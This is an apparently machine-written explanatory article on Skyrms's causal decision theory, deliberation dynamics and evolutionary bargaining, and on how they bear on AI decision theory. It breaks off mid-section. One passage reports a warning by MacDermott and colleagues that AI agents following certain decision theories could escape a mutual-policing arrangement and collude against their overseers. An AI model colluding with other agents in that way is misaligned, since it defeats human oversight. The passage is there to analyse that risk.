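# Brian Skyrms on deliberation, conventions and signals, and the use of this work in AI theory

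## Who is Brian Skyrms, and how does Skyrms's theory of rational choice work?

Brian Skyrms (born 1938) is an American philosopher who works on probability, rational choice, and the evolution of cooperation and communication. Skyrms models deliberation as a series of small changes of mind, social norms as the product of trial and error in a population, and the meaning of a signal as something senders and receivers build up through use. Some AI researchers are interested in these ideas because they want to know how an artificial agent should choose and what happens when many such agents interact.

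Skyrms studied economics and philosophy at Lehigh University and took a doctorate in philosophy at the University of Pittsburgh in 1964. He taught mainly at the University of Illinois in Chicago before moving to the University of California, Irvine, in 1980. In 2007 he added a professorship at Stanford, which now lists him as emeritus. In 1999 he won the Lakatos Prize, a leading award in the philosophy of science, and the National Academy of Sciences elected him a member, which is rare for a philosopher. *Choice and Chance* (1966) is a textbook of inductive logic. *Causal Necessity* (1980) and *Pragmatics and Empiricism* (1984) contain the theory of choice that this section explains, and *The Dynamics of Rational Deliberation* (1990) develops it into a theory of how deliberation unfolds. He then turned to fairness and cooperation in *Evolution of the Social Contract* (1996), returned to cooperation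 in *The Stag Hunt and the Evolution of Social Structure* (2004), and took up communication in *Signals* (2010).

Skyrms seems to have said almost nothing in public about AI itself. A forum user, C C (2022), in *Chance is all*, reposted excerpts from an interview in which Skyrms remarks that signaling networks driven by reinforcement learning (learning in which successful acts become more likely) have beaten human experts at chess, go and poker. He makes the remark to support his view that the theory of knowledge should study how information flows, which he also expressed in UC Irvine's *Extraordinarius winner shares his philosophy* (2011). He has no known statements on the risks, safety or governance of AI. His influence there comes through other people's work. For example, *The Tragedy of the AI Commons* (2020) cites four of his publications.

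### Expected utility and Newcomb's problem

Decision theorists rank acts by expected utility. To find an act's expected utility, they multiply the value to the agent of each possible outcome by its probability if the agent performs the act, then add up the products. Suppose a student values a pass at 100 and an evening of study at −10, and has a 90% chance of passing with study and 50% without. Studying is then worth 90 − 10 = 80, and not studying is worth 50. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* uses a similar student to illustrate a tempting mistake, which is to ignore that studying changes the chance of passing. The student reasons that study is wasted effort if she is going to pass, and also if she is going to fail, so she should not bother.

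So the probabilities must depend on the act, but there is a dispute over what sort of dependence counts. Under evidential decision theory (EDT), one should choose the act that would be the best news, using probabilities conditional on the act. Under causal decision theory (CDT), one should choose the act with the best expected outcome, counting what the act would cause but not what it is merely evidence for. The two views agree in the student's case, because studying is both a sign of passing and a cause of it.

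They disagree about Newcomb's problem, which the philosopher Robert Nozick published in 1969 and named after the physicist William Newcomb. An agent faces a transparent box containing $1,000 and an opaque box containing either $1,000,000 or nothing. The agent may take only the opaque box or both boxes. A reliable predictor has already forecast the choice, and put the million in the opaque box only if it predicted that the agent would take that box alone.

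| | Million in the opaque box | Opaque box empty |
|---|---|---|
| Take one box | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Take both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

*Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* (MacDermott, Everitt and Belardinelli, 2023) uses a predictor that is right 99% of the time. Conditional on taking one box, the million is there with probability 0.99, so the expected payoff is $990,000. Conditional on taking both, it is there with probability 0.01, so the expected payoff is 0.01 × 1,001,000 + 0.99 × 1,000 = $11,000. An evidential decision theorist therefore takes one box, and with these payoffs would do so for any predictor accuracy above 50.05%.

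A causal decision theorist answers that the money is already in the box or it isn't, and nothing the agent does now can change that. In each column of the table, the second row is $1,000 better.

The story is fanciful, but choices with the same structure are fairly common. A Newcomb-like problem is a choice in which an act is correlated with a state of the world that it does not cause. Often this is because someone has predicted the act, but the correlation can also arise without a prediction. If one gene gave people both a craving for some food and a disease, eating the food would be a sign of the disease but would not cause it.

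### Resiliency and the K-expectation

Skyrms came to this problem from the philosophy of science. *Causal Necessity* is largely about what makes a probability an objective chance and what makes a regularity a law. His answer to both is resiliency. A probability is resilient if it stays stable as one takes further facts into account.

Skyrms defined the resiliency of a probability as 1 minus the largest shift that any combination of facts from a given list would produce in it. For example, you might have one coin that you know is fair and another that you know has either two heads or two tails, with no idea which. Your probability of heads on the next toss is one half for both coins. Seeing the result of one earlier toss would leave that probability unchanged for the fair coin but move it to 1 or 0 for the trick coin. If the list contains only that result, the resiliency is 1 for the fair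 coin and 0.5 for the trick coin. On this account, calling one half the *chance* of heads means attributing high resiliency to it, and a law is a generalization whose high probability is similarly stable across many circumstances.

The score depends on the list, which is awkward for anyone who wants chance to be wholly independent of what we choose to hold fixed. Skyrms has to leave out facts that already settle the outcome, since learning that the coin landed heads would raise any probability of heads to 1. And if the world is deterministic, a full enough description of the toss would move even a fair coin's probability of heads from a half towards 0 or 1.

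For a theory of choice, though, there is a natural answer to what one should hold fixed: everything the agent cannot influence. Skyrms's measure of an act's value, the K-expectation, is the act's expected utility within each possible setting the agent cannot influence, averaged by the probability of each setting. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the formula, the K-expectation of an act A is

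Σᵢ P(Kᵢ) · Σⱼ P(Cⱼ | Kᵢ & A) · U(Cⱼ & Kᵢ & A)

Each Kᵢ is one full specification of the relevant factors outside the agent's influence, and exactly one of them is true. P(Kᵢ) is the agent's probability for it. Each Cⱼ is a way that the things the agent *can* influence might turn out, and P(Cⱼ | Kᵢ & A) is how likely that is in the setting Kᵢ if the agent does A. U is the value of the act, setting and outcome together. The inner sum is an ordinary expected utility for one fixed setting, and the outer sum averages over settings. The formula is causal only because the weight P(Kᵢ) is not conditional on A, so choosing an act cannot make a favorable setting count for more.

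Suppose, for example, that a patient has an illness that is mild or severe, with equal probability, and must decide whether to take a drug. The drug raises the chance of recovery from 80% to 90% if the illness is mild and from 30% to 40% if it is severe. Recovery is worth 100. Severity is the K and recovery the C, so taking the drug is worth 0.5 × 90 + 0.5 × 40 = 65, and refusing it is worth 0.5 × 80 + 0.5 × 30 = 55. Now suppose that severely ill patients tend to choose the drug, so that 90% of those who take it are severely ill, compared with 10% of those who refuse it. Conditional on taking the drug, the expected value falls to 0.1 × 90 + 0.9 × 40 = 45. Conditional on refusing it, the expected value rises to 0.9 × 80 + 0.1 × 30 = 75. A patient who used these conditional figures to decide would refuse the drug, even though it improves the chance of recovery whether the illness is mild or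 severe.

In Newcomb's problem, the K's are the two possible contents of the opaque box. Let p be the agent's probability that the box contains $1,000,000. Taking only the opaque box has an expected value of 1,000,000p dollars. Taking both boxes has an expected value of 1,001,000p + 1,000(1 − p), or 1,000,000p + 1,000 dollars, so it is worth $1,000 more whatever p is.

The K's must be factors that the agent cannot influence. Suppose we divided the possibilities into "the prediction is right" and "the prediction is wrong", and gave the first a fixed probability of 0.99. The expected value would be $990,000 for taking one box and $11,000 for taking both, the same as in the evidential calculation. But the agent's choice helps determine whether the prediction is right, so these two possibilities cannot serve as K's. Anyone applying the formula must therefore make causal judgments first, because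 the formula cannot supply them.

Other founders of CDT represented causal judgments differently. Allan Gibbard and William Harper (1978) weighted outcomes by the probability of conditionals such as "if I took both boxes, I would get $1,000". This method causes problems when no such conditional is true. Gallow's *Counterfactual Decision Theory Is Causal Decision Theory* gives the example of paying $100 for a bet that returns $1 if a coin lands heads. If it is indeterminate how the coin would land, "I would lose $99" and "I would lose $100" both get probability zero, so the bet gets value zero and looks acceptable, even though you are certain to lose money. David Lewis (1981) avoided this by averaging over hypotheses about what the *chances* would be if one chose each act. Skyrms also works with chances, but he wished to "avoid unanalyzed counterfactual machinery as much as possible", so he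 began with factors outside the agent's influence and analyzed the conditionals in terms of chance. Gallow proves that, under fairly mild assumptions, Lewis's method and Skyrms's give every act the same value, though Lewis and Skyrms take different notions as basic.

The best-known objection applies to every version of causal decision theory. People who take one box leave with a million and people who take both leave with a thousand, so it is odd to call the poorer group rational. Causal decision theorists reply that the predictor rewards irrationality, and many add that it would be rational to *become* a one-boxer beforehand, if one could. Defenders of EDT have also tried to show that their theory leads to the same choices as causal decision theory. In the tickle defense, Ellery Eells argued that an agent who knows their own beliefs and desires already has whatever evidence the act would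 provide. A patient who notices an inclination to take the drug, for example, learns nothing more about the severity of their illness by taking it. This argument works for agents with good self-knowledge, but it fails if the agent can't see their own motives or if the predictor knows more about the agent's decision-making than the agent does.

### Copies of one program

For computer programs that last condition is not exotic. MacDermott and colleagues point out that humans rarely meet exact copies of themselves or perfect predictors of their behavior, while other agents can duplicate or inspect the source code or weights of an AI system. The standard case is the prisoner's dilemma between twins. Soares and Fallenstein (2014), in *Toward Idealized Decision Theory*, give it these payoffs, with the row player's first:

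| | Other cooperates | Other defects |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | 2, 2 | 0, 3 |
| Defect | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies, one for each player, from which no player gains by changing strategy alone. In this game the only equilibrium is for both to defect, though both would prefer mutual cooperation. Suppose the players are identical deterministic programs that cannot communicate, and each knows the other is a copy. The copy's act lies outside the agent's causal influence, so it is a K. If the agent gives probability p to the copy's cooperating, cooperation is worth 2p and defection 2p + 1. A causal decision theorist therefore defects, the copy does the same, and each gets 1. An evidential decision theorist expects the copy to make the same choice, so it cooperates, and each gets 2. Evidential decision theory still favors cooperating against an opponent who acts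 alike only 90% of the time, since cooperating is then worth 1.8 and defecting 1.2.

Soares and Fallenstein, researchers on AI alignment (making AI systems act in line with human interests), think this counts against CDT. The causal calculation holds one program's act fixed while varying the other's, even though the two acts logically cannot differ. They concede that if someone could reprogram one agent *after* the copying, making it defect would be right, but their objection concerns a programmer who writes the code that both copies will run.

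That concession narrows the disagreement considerably. The programmer's choice affects what both copies do, so neither copy's act is a K, and the K-expectation is 2 for cooperative code and 1 for defecting code. Skyrms's formula therefore recommends writing cooperative code, as its critics do. The disagreement is over what a copy should do once it is running, when it can no longer affect what its twin does.

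The copies' failure to cooperate is sometimes desirable for AI safety. Some proposals for controlling AI systems have several agents police one another, in the hope that mutual defection will keep each of them honest. MacDermott and colleagues warn that agents following some decision theories could escape that equilibrium and collude against their overseers.

Soares and Fallenstein cite Skyrms's *Causal Necessity* for his dissatisfaction with EDT, and add a case of their own. A trading program would lose $150 million if a certain scandal broke. An honest researcher knows whether the scandal is real and can predict what the program will do. The researcher demands $100 million only if there is no scandal and the program will pay, or there is a scandal and the program won't pay. Under EDT the program pays, because paying is a sign that there is no scandal. Under Skyrms's K-expectation it refuses,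 because paying doesn't affect whether the scandal is real and costs $100 million either way. To formalize CDT, however, Soares and Fallenstein use the computer scientist Judea Pearl's causal graphs, not Skyrms's formula.

### The value of knowledge

An agent may also be able to get more information before choosing. Free information never lowers expected utility for an agent who will update coherently and then choose the best act. I. J. Good published this classic result in 1967, and Frank Ramsey had reached it decades earlier in a note that Skyrms later wrote about.

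Suppose a correct guess between two equally likely states pays 10 and a wrong guess pays nothing. Guessing now has an expected payoff of 5. If the agent first sees a signal that is right 80% of the time, it will follow the signal whichever state it indicates, and the expected payoff rises to 8. The signal is therefore worth 3, and the agent should be willing to pay anything less than that to see it.

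The proof is short. Let e range over the things the agent might observe. Someone who chooses now must settle on one act for every e, and someone who looks first may pick the best act for each e separately:

max over A of Σₑ P(e) · EU(A | e) ≤ Σₑ P(e) · max over A of EU(A | e)

The right-hand side cannot be smaller, because the agent who looks can ignore the result. It is larger only if some observation would change the act. If one state had started with a probability of 90%, an 80% accurate signal would still leave that state the most probable, so seeing the signal would be worth nothing.

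This result depends on several assumptions. The information must be free, and the agent must trust their later self to use it well. Looking must not change the payoffs, which rules out many ordinary strategic situations. For example, if card players see someone peek at the cards, they won't want to bet against that person. Looking also must not itself be evidence about the state of the world, in the way that the agent's choice is in Newcomb's problem.

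If an evidential decision theorist can look into the opaque box for free before choosing, they will take both boxes after looking, because the choice is no longer evidence about contents they can see. The predictor has very probably foreseen this and left the box empty. With the 99% predictor, looking first has an expected value of $11,000 and choosing blind has one of $990,000, so the agent turns down the free information and would pay a large sum to avoid it. A causal decision theorist takes both boxes either way and loses nothing by looking. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Nielsen (2024) shows that only causal decision theory respects the value of information, which would give Skyrms's interests in causal choice and the value of knowledge a common basis.

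However, the result holds only with restrictions. Suppose an agent is 60% confident of state X and can bet on X or Y, winning 10 if correct, so that betting on X is worth 6. Suppose also that people who choose to look are mostly in state Y, and that what they see is nearly useless. After looking, the agent would treat having looked as evidence for Y, become confident of Y, and bet on it. By the agent's current probabilities, that bet is worth 4. A causal decision theorist, who gives no weight now to what looking would indicate, therefore declines to look.

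### Dynamic coherence

Updating coherently, or dynamic coherence, requires that your probability for an event today equal the expected value of your probability for it tomorrow. If you expect, on average, to be more confident tomorrow that it will rain on Saturday, you should already be more confident today.

A bettor can make an agent who breaks the rule lose money for certain. Suppose the agent's probability of rain is 0.5 today, but the agent thinks it is equally likely to be 0.9 or 0.5 tomorrow, an average of 0.7. The agent sells the bettor a ticket that pays 1 if it rains, at today's fair price of 0.50. Tomorrow the agent buys it back at the new fair price, losing either 0.40 or nothing. Today the bettor also offers an even bet on tomorrow's probability, in which the agent wins 0.20 if it is 0.9 and loses 0.20 if it is 0.5. The agent considers each trade fair, but together they lose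 the agent 0.20 whichever probability the agent ends up with, and whether or not it rains.

The rule does not mention how the agent learns, which made it useful to Skyrms, who wrote several papers on radical probabilism, Richard Jeffrey's view that experience may shift our probabilities without making us certain of anything. On that view, the agent may not have learned any proposition for certain, in which case it cannot use the usual rule of conditioning on the evidence. The requirement on averages still applies, and Skyrms showed that it is enough to recover the value-of-knowledge theorem. The AI researcher Abram Demski has a LessWrong post called "Radical Probabilism", but the term is Jeffrey's, so the title alone does not show that Skyrms influenced the post.

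The rule supported by the argument from certain loss binds only an agent who regards a coming change of mind as learning. A driver may know at seven o'clock that by midnight, after several drinks, they will be 95% sure of getting home safely. Raising the estimate at seven to match would be absurd, even though a bettor could profit from the mismatch. The driver doesn't regard the change as learning, and does better to hand over the car keys at seven than to wait and decide at midnight.

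## What should an agent do when leaning towards a choice makes it look worse?

To work out a K-expectation, an agent needs probabilities for the things it can't influence. In Newcomb's problem, a causal decision theorist makes the same choice whatever these probabilities are, but in some other problems the choice depends on them, and they change as the agent deliberates.

The standard example is Death in Damascus, which Gibbard and Harper published in 1978. A man in Damascus meets Death, who promises to come for him the next day. He flees to Aleppo and finds Death waiting, because the appointment was in Aleppo. Suppose the man knows that Death writes an appointment book weeks ahead, using very reliable predictions, and that he will die only if the book names the city he is in. If he expects to stay, he has strong evidence that the book names Damascus, so Aleppo looks safer, but once he expects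 to leave, Damascus looks safer. Armendt (2019) points out in *Causal Decision Theory and Decision Instability* that Skyrms's "mean demon" example, from a 1982 article, has the same form.

A choice or policy is ratifiable if it still looks best assuming the agent has adopted it. Under CDT, taking both boxes in Newcomb's problem is ratifiable, but neither going nor staying is ratifiable in Death in Damascus.

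### Deliberation as a process

In *The Dynamics of Rational Deliberation*, Skyrms (1990) represents an agent's leaning as the probabilities it assigns to its own acts, which change as it deliberates. The value of the "status quo" is the average of the acts' expected utilities, weighted by these probabilities. The agent repeatedly evaluates the acts, shifts probability towards those that are better than the status quo, and revises its beliefs about the world to fit what it now expects to do. It is in a deliberational equilibrium when further deliberation gives it no reason to change the probabilities of its acts.

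Many rules for shifting probability would do. Skyrms asks that a rule "seek the good", which Pacuit, in *Models of Strategic Reasoning*, spells out as two conditions. The rule raises the probability of an act only if the act beats the status quo, and it raises the total probability of all the acts that do. Every such rule comes to rest at the same states. *Deliberation Dynamics*, an online simulator of Skyrms's model, uses one called the Nash rule:

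new p(A) = [k · p(A) + c(A)] / [k + sum of c over all acts]

Here c(A) is the act's advantage over the status quo, or zero if it has none, and k measures caution. The larger k is, the less the agent moves in one round.

Suppose survival is worth 10 and death 0, and the man trusts the prediction completely. His probability that Death will be in Damascus then always equals p, his probability of staying there, so staying is worth 10(1 − p) and leaving is worth 10p. If he starts at p = 0.2, staying is worth 8 and leaving is worth 2. The status quo is worth 0.2 × 8 + 0.8 × 2 = 3.2, so staying has an advantage of 4.8 over it. With k = 10, the new p is (2 + 4.8) / (10 + 4.8) = 0.46. The next round brings it to 0.48, and it settles at 0.5, where the two cities look equally good.

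With k = 1 the man overreacts. His p jumps to 0.86, then drops to 0.12, and keeps swinging. When p is close to 0.5, each round multiplies its distance from 0.5 by 1 − 5/k, so in this example k must exceed 2.5 for deliberation to settle. Armendt notes that the swings disappear if deliberation is continuous.

The resting point need not be p = 0.5. If staying in Damascus brings a bonus of 1, the options tie when 10(1 − p) + 1 = 10p, which gives p = 0.55. At that point the man knows what probability to give to staying, but he still has to choose and has no reason to prefer either city.

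### Players who deliberate about each other

Skyrms used the same process to move from individual choice to game theory. Suppose two players each choose *a* or *b*. Each gets 2 if both choose *a*, 1 if both choose *b*, and nothing otherwise. Each knows the other's payoffs, starting probabilities and rule of deliberation, knows that the other knows this, and so on. Each can therefore work out how the other's leaning will change in every round, and use the result to predict what the other will do.

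If both start with a probability of 0.2 for *a*, then *a* is worth 0.4 and *b* is worth 0.8, so both shift towards *b* and end up with the worse of the two coordinated outcomes. If both had started above one third, they would have ended at *a*. In either case they stop only at a Nash equilibrium, where neither can improve on the status quo given what the other is expected to do.

The Grantome summary of Skyrms's research grant states this result for "ideal conditions of common knowledge" and lists weaker conditions as something to investigate. The assumption matters because players who misjudge each other's starting points may each deliberate flawlessly and still choose acts that don't fit together. Even with common knowledge, incautious players may keep swinging like the man with k = 1.

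### Murder Lesion

In 2007 the philosopher Andy Egan used an unstable problem as a counterexample to CDT. Mary is deciding whether to shoot her rival, Alfred. Hitting him is worth 10 to her, missing −10, and not shooting 0. She is a trained shot and doubts that she will shoot. But a brain lesion tends to cause both murder attempts and bad aim, and most people who shoot have it.

Suppose that 90% of people who shoot have the lesion and 10% of people who don't shoot have it, and that the lesion always makes people miss while everyone else hits. If Mary gives herself a 10% chance of shooting, her probability of having the lesion is 0.18, so shooting is worth 0.82 × 10 − 0.18 × 10 = 6.4. Egan objects that CDT therefore tells her to shoot, even though anyone who shoots should expect to miss. Once Mary is sure that she will shoot, her probability of having the lesion rises to 0.9 and shooting is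 worth −8.

Armendt replies that CDT never requires Mary to act on beliefs she has given up. Shooting is best given her initial beliefs, but once she expects to shoot, refraining is best. Egan also stops the deliberation after one step. If Mary expects to refrain, she should again think that she probably lacks the lesion, which makes shooting look good. With the figures above, the two options are equally good when she is 50% likely to shoot.

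Frank Arntzenius (2008) and James Joyce (2012) had already used Skyrms's model to defend CDT, but both gave the equilibrium a special status. For Arntzenius, an ideally rational agent is always in equilibrium, and the story of deliberation only helps us see that an equilibrium exists. The agent performs a mixed act with the equilibrium probabilities. Joyce argues that an agent must use all the free, relevant evidence before acting. Each round of deliberation supplies more of this evidence until the agent reaches equilibrium, and then it may pick any of the tied acts.

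Armendt thinks neither requirement is necessary, and that an agent should do whatever looks best when deliberation ends, even if time ran out. If Mary must act on her first thought, Armendt would let her shoot, while Arntzenius would fault her for being out of equilibrium. Joyce would fault her too, unless thinking further had a drawback. Of the three, Armendt is probably closest to Skyrms, who wrote that an agent's present expected utilities are "in a sense" its best estimate of the final ones. The three views differ little in practice, since the equilibrium of a lopsided problem is hard to find and all three philosophers can accept Armendt's rule of thumb, which is to just pick an option.

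These replies answer the charge that CDT requires Mary to act on her initial beliefs. Egan wanted the verdict that shooting is irrational, but none of the replies makes it irrational at equilibrium.

### Is there always an equilibrium to find?

The method assumes that deliberators can assign probabilities to their own acts, which the philosopher Isaac Levi denied. A common argument for his view is that we can usually measure how confident people are by the odds they would accept, but someone who bets on their own act can perform it and collect. Defenders of such probabilities answer that people clearly have expectations about what they will decide, regardless of what bets reveal.

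A different problem arises if indecision itself makes the outcome worse. Skyrms values a state of indecision as the weighted average of the values of the acts it might lead to, and this assumption lets him prove that every decision problem has an equilibrium. Schwarz, in *Decision problems without equilibria*, gives a case in which the average is wrong. Suppose death is worth −10 and survival 0, and Death can foresee even how an undecided man will break the tie. The undecided man is certain to die, so his state is worth −10. He still thinks that each city has a 50% chance of being safe, so going to either one is worth −5. Both choices are better than staying undecided, but neither is ratifiable, so the problem has no equilibrium.

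A commenter objected that if we list indecision as a third option, the problem does have an equilibrium, with equal probabilities for the two cities and zero for indecision. But being evenly split between the cities is indecision, so the theory would require and forbid the same state. The commenter concluded that indecision should not count as an option. Schwarz agreed, but maintained that a theory that offers indecision as a solution must take the drawbacks of indecision into account. Schwarz does not claim to know what the man should do.

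### Can evidential deliberators reach the same choice?

Skyrms also used his model against the tickle defense, the claim that evidential decision theorists who know their own beliefs and desires will take both boxes in Newcomb's problem. In *Reconciling Evidential and Causal Decision Theory*, Huttegger (2023) reconstructs Skyrms's argument and then tries to avoid its conclusion.

Suppose an evidential deliberator begins evenly split between taking one box and taking both. Taking one box is strong evidence of the million, so the agent leans towards one box. As the agent becomes surer of its choice, it learns more about its own motives, and the act itself becomes weaker evidence. This shrinks the gap between the probability of the million given one box and its probability given both. The options tie when the gap reaches 0.001, because 0.001 × $1,000,000 equals the $1,000 in the transparent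 box. In Skyrms's model the gap depends only on how sure the agent is, so nothing changes once the options tie. The agent is then nearly certain of taking one box but still undecided, and it may arguably take either option because they are tied. CDT permits only taking both.

Huttegger asks why a rational agent would stop thinking there. The options are tied, but the act still carries some evidence, so there is more to learn. In Huttegger's model, the gap keeps closing during the tie. Once it falls below 0.001, taking both boxes becomes better, and the agent ends up certain of taking both.

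Like the original tickle defense, this can fail if the predictor knows more about the agent's decision-making than the agent can discover, because the gap may then never close far enough. Huttegger accepts this limit and says that such an agent does not act with "integrity", since something besides its beliefs, desires and decision rule influences its choice.

The reconciliation also does not carry over neatly to Death in Damascus. Khan (2023), in *Metatickles and Death in Damascus*, studies a version in which fleeing lowers the payoff by 1. This version has the same causal equilibrium as the earlier one with a bonus for staying. Once act and prediction are independent, staying is better if the probability that Death is in Damascus is below 0.55, and fleeing is better above that. The result therefore depends on exactly how the evidence fades during deliberation, unlike in Newcomb's problem,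 where taking both boxes is better at every probability.

### Learning agents

An artificial agent can face these problems without deliberating. Drivers who learn that self-driving cars are timid may cut in front of them, so a car's results depend on its general policy as well as on what it does at a given moment. *Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments* (Bell, Linsefors and colleagues, 2021) studies value-based learners in such settings. These learners estimate the reward for each action and increasingly choose the action with the highest estimate. Levi's worry doesn't arise for them, because a policy is a set of probabilities for actions.

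Bell and colleagues proved that if such a learner's policy converges and its estimates become accurate, the final policy must be ratifiable, meaning that every action the learner still takes has the highest expected reward given that policy. Otherwise the learner would eventually estimate that another action was better and change its policy.

A ratifiable policy can still be poor. In their version of Newcomb's problem, always taking one box earns 10 and always taking both earns 5. But if the policy is held fixed, whatever it is, taking both boxes earns 5 more than taking one, so the only ratifiable policy is to take both. A learner of this kind cannot converge to the best policy.

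In Bell and colleagues' version of Death in Damascus, Death can predict the policy but not the random draw from it. Choosing each city half the time is both the best policy and the only ratifiable one. Epsilon-greedy learners, a common type, take the action with the highest estimated reward except for occasional random exploration. They never mix the two cities evenly, so they never converge. Softmax learners, which choose better-looking actions more often but not always, can mix. In a version where meeting Death in Aleppo gives a reward of 5 instead of 0, the ratifiable policy is to go to Aleppo two thirds of the time. In simulations, softmax learners reliably found this policy if they reduced their randomness slowly enough. This resembles the role of caution in the Nash rule. Bell and colleagues also constructed a three-action problem in which softmax learners almost surely never converge.

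They do not cite Skyrms, and they take ratifiability from the wider decision theory literature. Their theorem does not cover policy-gradient methods, which adjust a policy's probabilities directly and are usually used to train language models. One remedy they mention is to estimate the value of whole policies instead of single actions.

### Functional decision theory

Functional decision theory (FDT) makes a similar change to the decision principle itself. Under FDT, an agent should ask what would happen if its decision procedure produced a given output, counting every effect of that procedure and of reliable predictions of it. In *Cheating Death in Damascus*, Levinstein and Soares offer FDT as a better answer than Skyrms's model. They cite Skyrms's 1980 and 1990 books and discuss his model through the work of Joyce and Arntzenius.

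In their version of the story, survival is worth $1,000 and fleeing costs $1. A causal deliberator settles at a 50.05% probability of staying, so nearly half the time it pays a dollar to die somewhere else. An FDT agent reasons that Death will be wherever its procedure sends it, and stays. They then add a third option, climbing Mount Olympus:

| | Death in Aleppo | Death in Damascus | Death on Olympus |
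|---|---|---|---|
| Go to Aleppo | 0 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Stay in Damascus | 1,000 | 0 | 1,000 |
| Climb Olympus | −1 | −1 | 500 |

Olympus is worse than either city no matter where Death is, so a causal decision theorist never climbs it and gets 0. The FDT agent climbs it and gets 500. Unlike an evidential decision theorist, the FDT agent also refuses to pay a blackmailer when paying would only be a sign of good news.

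FDT does less well on Murder Lesion. In Levinstein and Soares's version, 20% of people have the lesion and a miss has a payoff of −30. If shooting and the lesion are almost perfectly correlated, a causal deliberator who acts on its equilibrium probabilities shoots a quarter of the time and averages −7.5, while someone who never shoots gets 0. But when Levinstein and Soares spell out how the lesion might work, FDT recommends shooting. They concede that those who shoot may do worse on average, and attribute this to factors outside the theory's control. Causal decision theorists give much the same explanation for why people who take both boxes in Newcomb's problem end up poorer.

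Yudkowsky put another difficulty to Joyce in conversation. Suppose the man chooses a city and, in the same choice, decides whether to buy a $1 ticket that pays $11 if he survives. At 50/50 he thinks either city has an even chance of being safe, so he expects the ticket to gain him 0.5 × 11 − 1 = $4.50, and he buys it. But the prediction is almost surely right, so he has almost surely wasted the dollar.

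A causal theorist can point out that the man would refuse the ticket if someone offered it separately, since he expects to die and buying it won't help. He buys it only as part of a choice of city, where he holds Death's location fixed. Schwarz's *Dicing with death* suggests a further reply. The paper discusses a similar case, in which the man can pay to toss a coin that Death can't predict, and CDT seems to advise against paying. If Death can't foresee how the man will break a tie, indecision already gives him an even chance of survival for free, and by the same reasoning the ticket is a good buy. If Death can foresee it, then 50/50 is not an equilibrium, and CDT doesn't recommend it. The reply works, but CDT then has no stable advice to give, as Schwarz admits elsewhere.

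The forum post *Making equilibrium CDT into FDT in one+ easy step* argues that Joyce's theory is already halfway to FDT. In its version of the problem, the man chooses only a probability of fleeing, and an outside random process picks the city. If Death also foresees the outcome of that process, the man dies whatever he chooses, so the best probability of fleeing is zero. The post treats this as causally the same problem as the original, but the answer changes. However, the argument lets Death's location vary with the man's choice, which a causal theorist rejects. The post discusses Joyce but does not mention Skyrms.

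Schwarz's *On Functional Decision Theory* criticizes an earlier presentation of the theory (FDT) by Yudkowsky and Soares. Suppose a blackmailer will ruin you unless you pay $1, and you will never face such a threat again. Under FDT, you should refuse, because people who refuse are less likely to be threatened. Schwarz calls this insane, since you have already been threatened. Whether FDT agents do better also depends on which situations are compared. They may face fewer threats, but they do worse once threatened, and someone could set out to punish anyone who follows FDT.

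The technical objection is harder to dismiss. An FDT agent must suppose that a mathematical function gives an output that it does not give. In ordinary mathematics, anything follows from such a supposition, so the agent needs another way to work out what would happen. Levinstein and Soares acknowledge that no full theory of such suppositions exists.

Schwarz would rather change what agents want. If each twin in a prisoner's dilemma cares as much about the other's sentence as about their own, both cooperate under ordinary CDT. A proud person may prefer ruin to paying a blackmailer, and so attract fewer threats. Schwarz recommends Skyrms's *Evolution of the Social Contract* for an account of how such motives could evolve.

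## How can fairness and cooperation arise without foresight?

In Skyrms's *Evolution of the Social Contract* (1996, second edition 2014), agents inherit or copy their strategies instead of deliberating, and strategies that earn more become more common. In an early example, two people divide a chocolate cake to which neither has any special claim. Each independently demands a share. If the demands add up to more than the whole cake, neither gets anything. Otherwise, each gets what they demanded.

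Most people ask for half, but the theory of rational choice does not explain why. Alexander and Skyrms (1999), in *Bargaining with Neighbors*, point out that if Jack demands 90% and Jill demands 10%, neither can gain by changing only their own demand, so these demands are a Nash equilibrium, just as an equal split is.

### The replicator dynamics

Skyrms's usual model of evolution is the replicator dynamics, a rule by which a strategy's share of a population grows when it earns more than the population average and shrinks when it earns less:

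rate of change of xᵢ = xᵢ · (uᵢ − ū)

Here xᵢ is the share of the population using strategy i, uᵢ is that strategy's average payoff, and ū is the average payoff of the whole population. Payoffs are offspring in biology and, in culture, whatever success leads others to imitate. In *Reply to critics*, Skyrms (1999) defends the rule as a model of imitation.

Suppose that people can demand only 1/3 of the cake (modest), 1/2 (fair) or 2/3 (greedy), and that they meet at random.

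| Strategy | Average payoff |
|---|---|
| Modest | 1/3 |
| Fair | 1/2 × the share of people who are not greedy |
| Greedy | 2/3 × the share of people who are modest |

If 30% are modest, 40% fair and 30% greedy, their payoffs are 0.33, 0.35 and 0.20, and the average is 0.30. A generational version of the rule multiplies each type's share by its payoff divided by the average payoff. The next generation is then 33% modest, 47% fair and 20% greedy, and before long nearly everyone is fair.

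But a population can also get stuck. If half the people are modest and half are greedy, both types earn 1/3. A fair newcomer gets nothing from the greedy half and so earns only 1/4, and the fair strategy dies out. Everyone is worse off than in an all-fair population, where each person earns 1/2.

How likely a population is to get stuck depends on each equilibrium's basin of attraction, the set of starting points from which the process ends at that equilibrium. Alexander and Skyrms estimated the basins for a finer version of the game, in which two people divide ten dimes. Of 100,000 randomly chosen starting populations, 62,209 ended with everyone demanding five. Another 27,469 ended with a mix of people demanding four and people demanding six, and the remaining 10,322 ended in more unequal mixes.

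Occasional random experiments can move a population out of an unequal mix, and the economist Peyton Young proved that a population with very rare experiments spends almost all its time at fair division in the long run. Getting there may take a very long time, though. For a population of 10,000 stuck at four and six to leave that mix, 1,334 of the people who demand six would have to try demanding five at the same time.

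### Meeting one's own kind

Skyrms's main remedy in the book is correlation of encounters, which means that individuals meet others with the same strategy more often than they would by chance. If a share x of the population uses a strategy, each user meets another user of it with probability x + r(1 − x), where r measures the correlation. The probability of meeting a user of any other strategy is that strategy's share multiplied by 1 − r.

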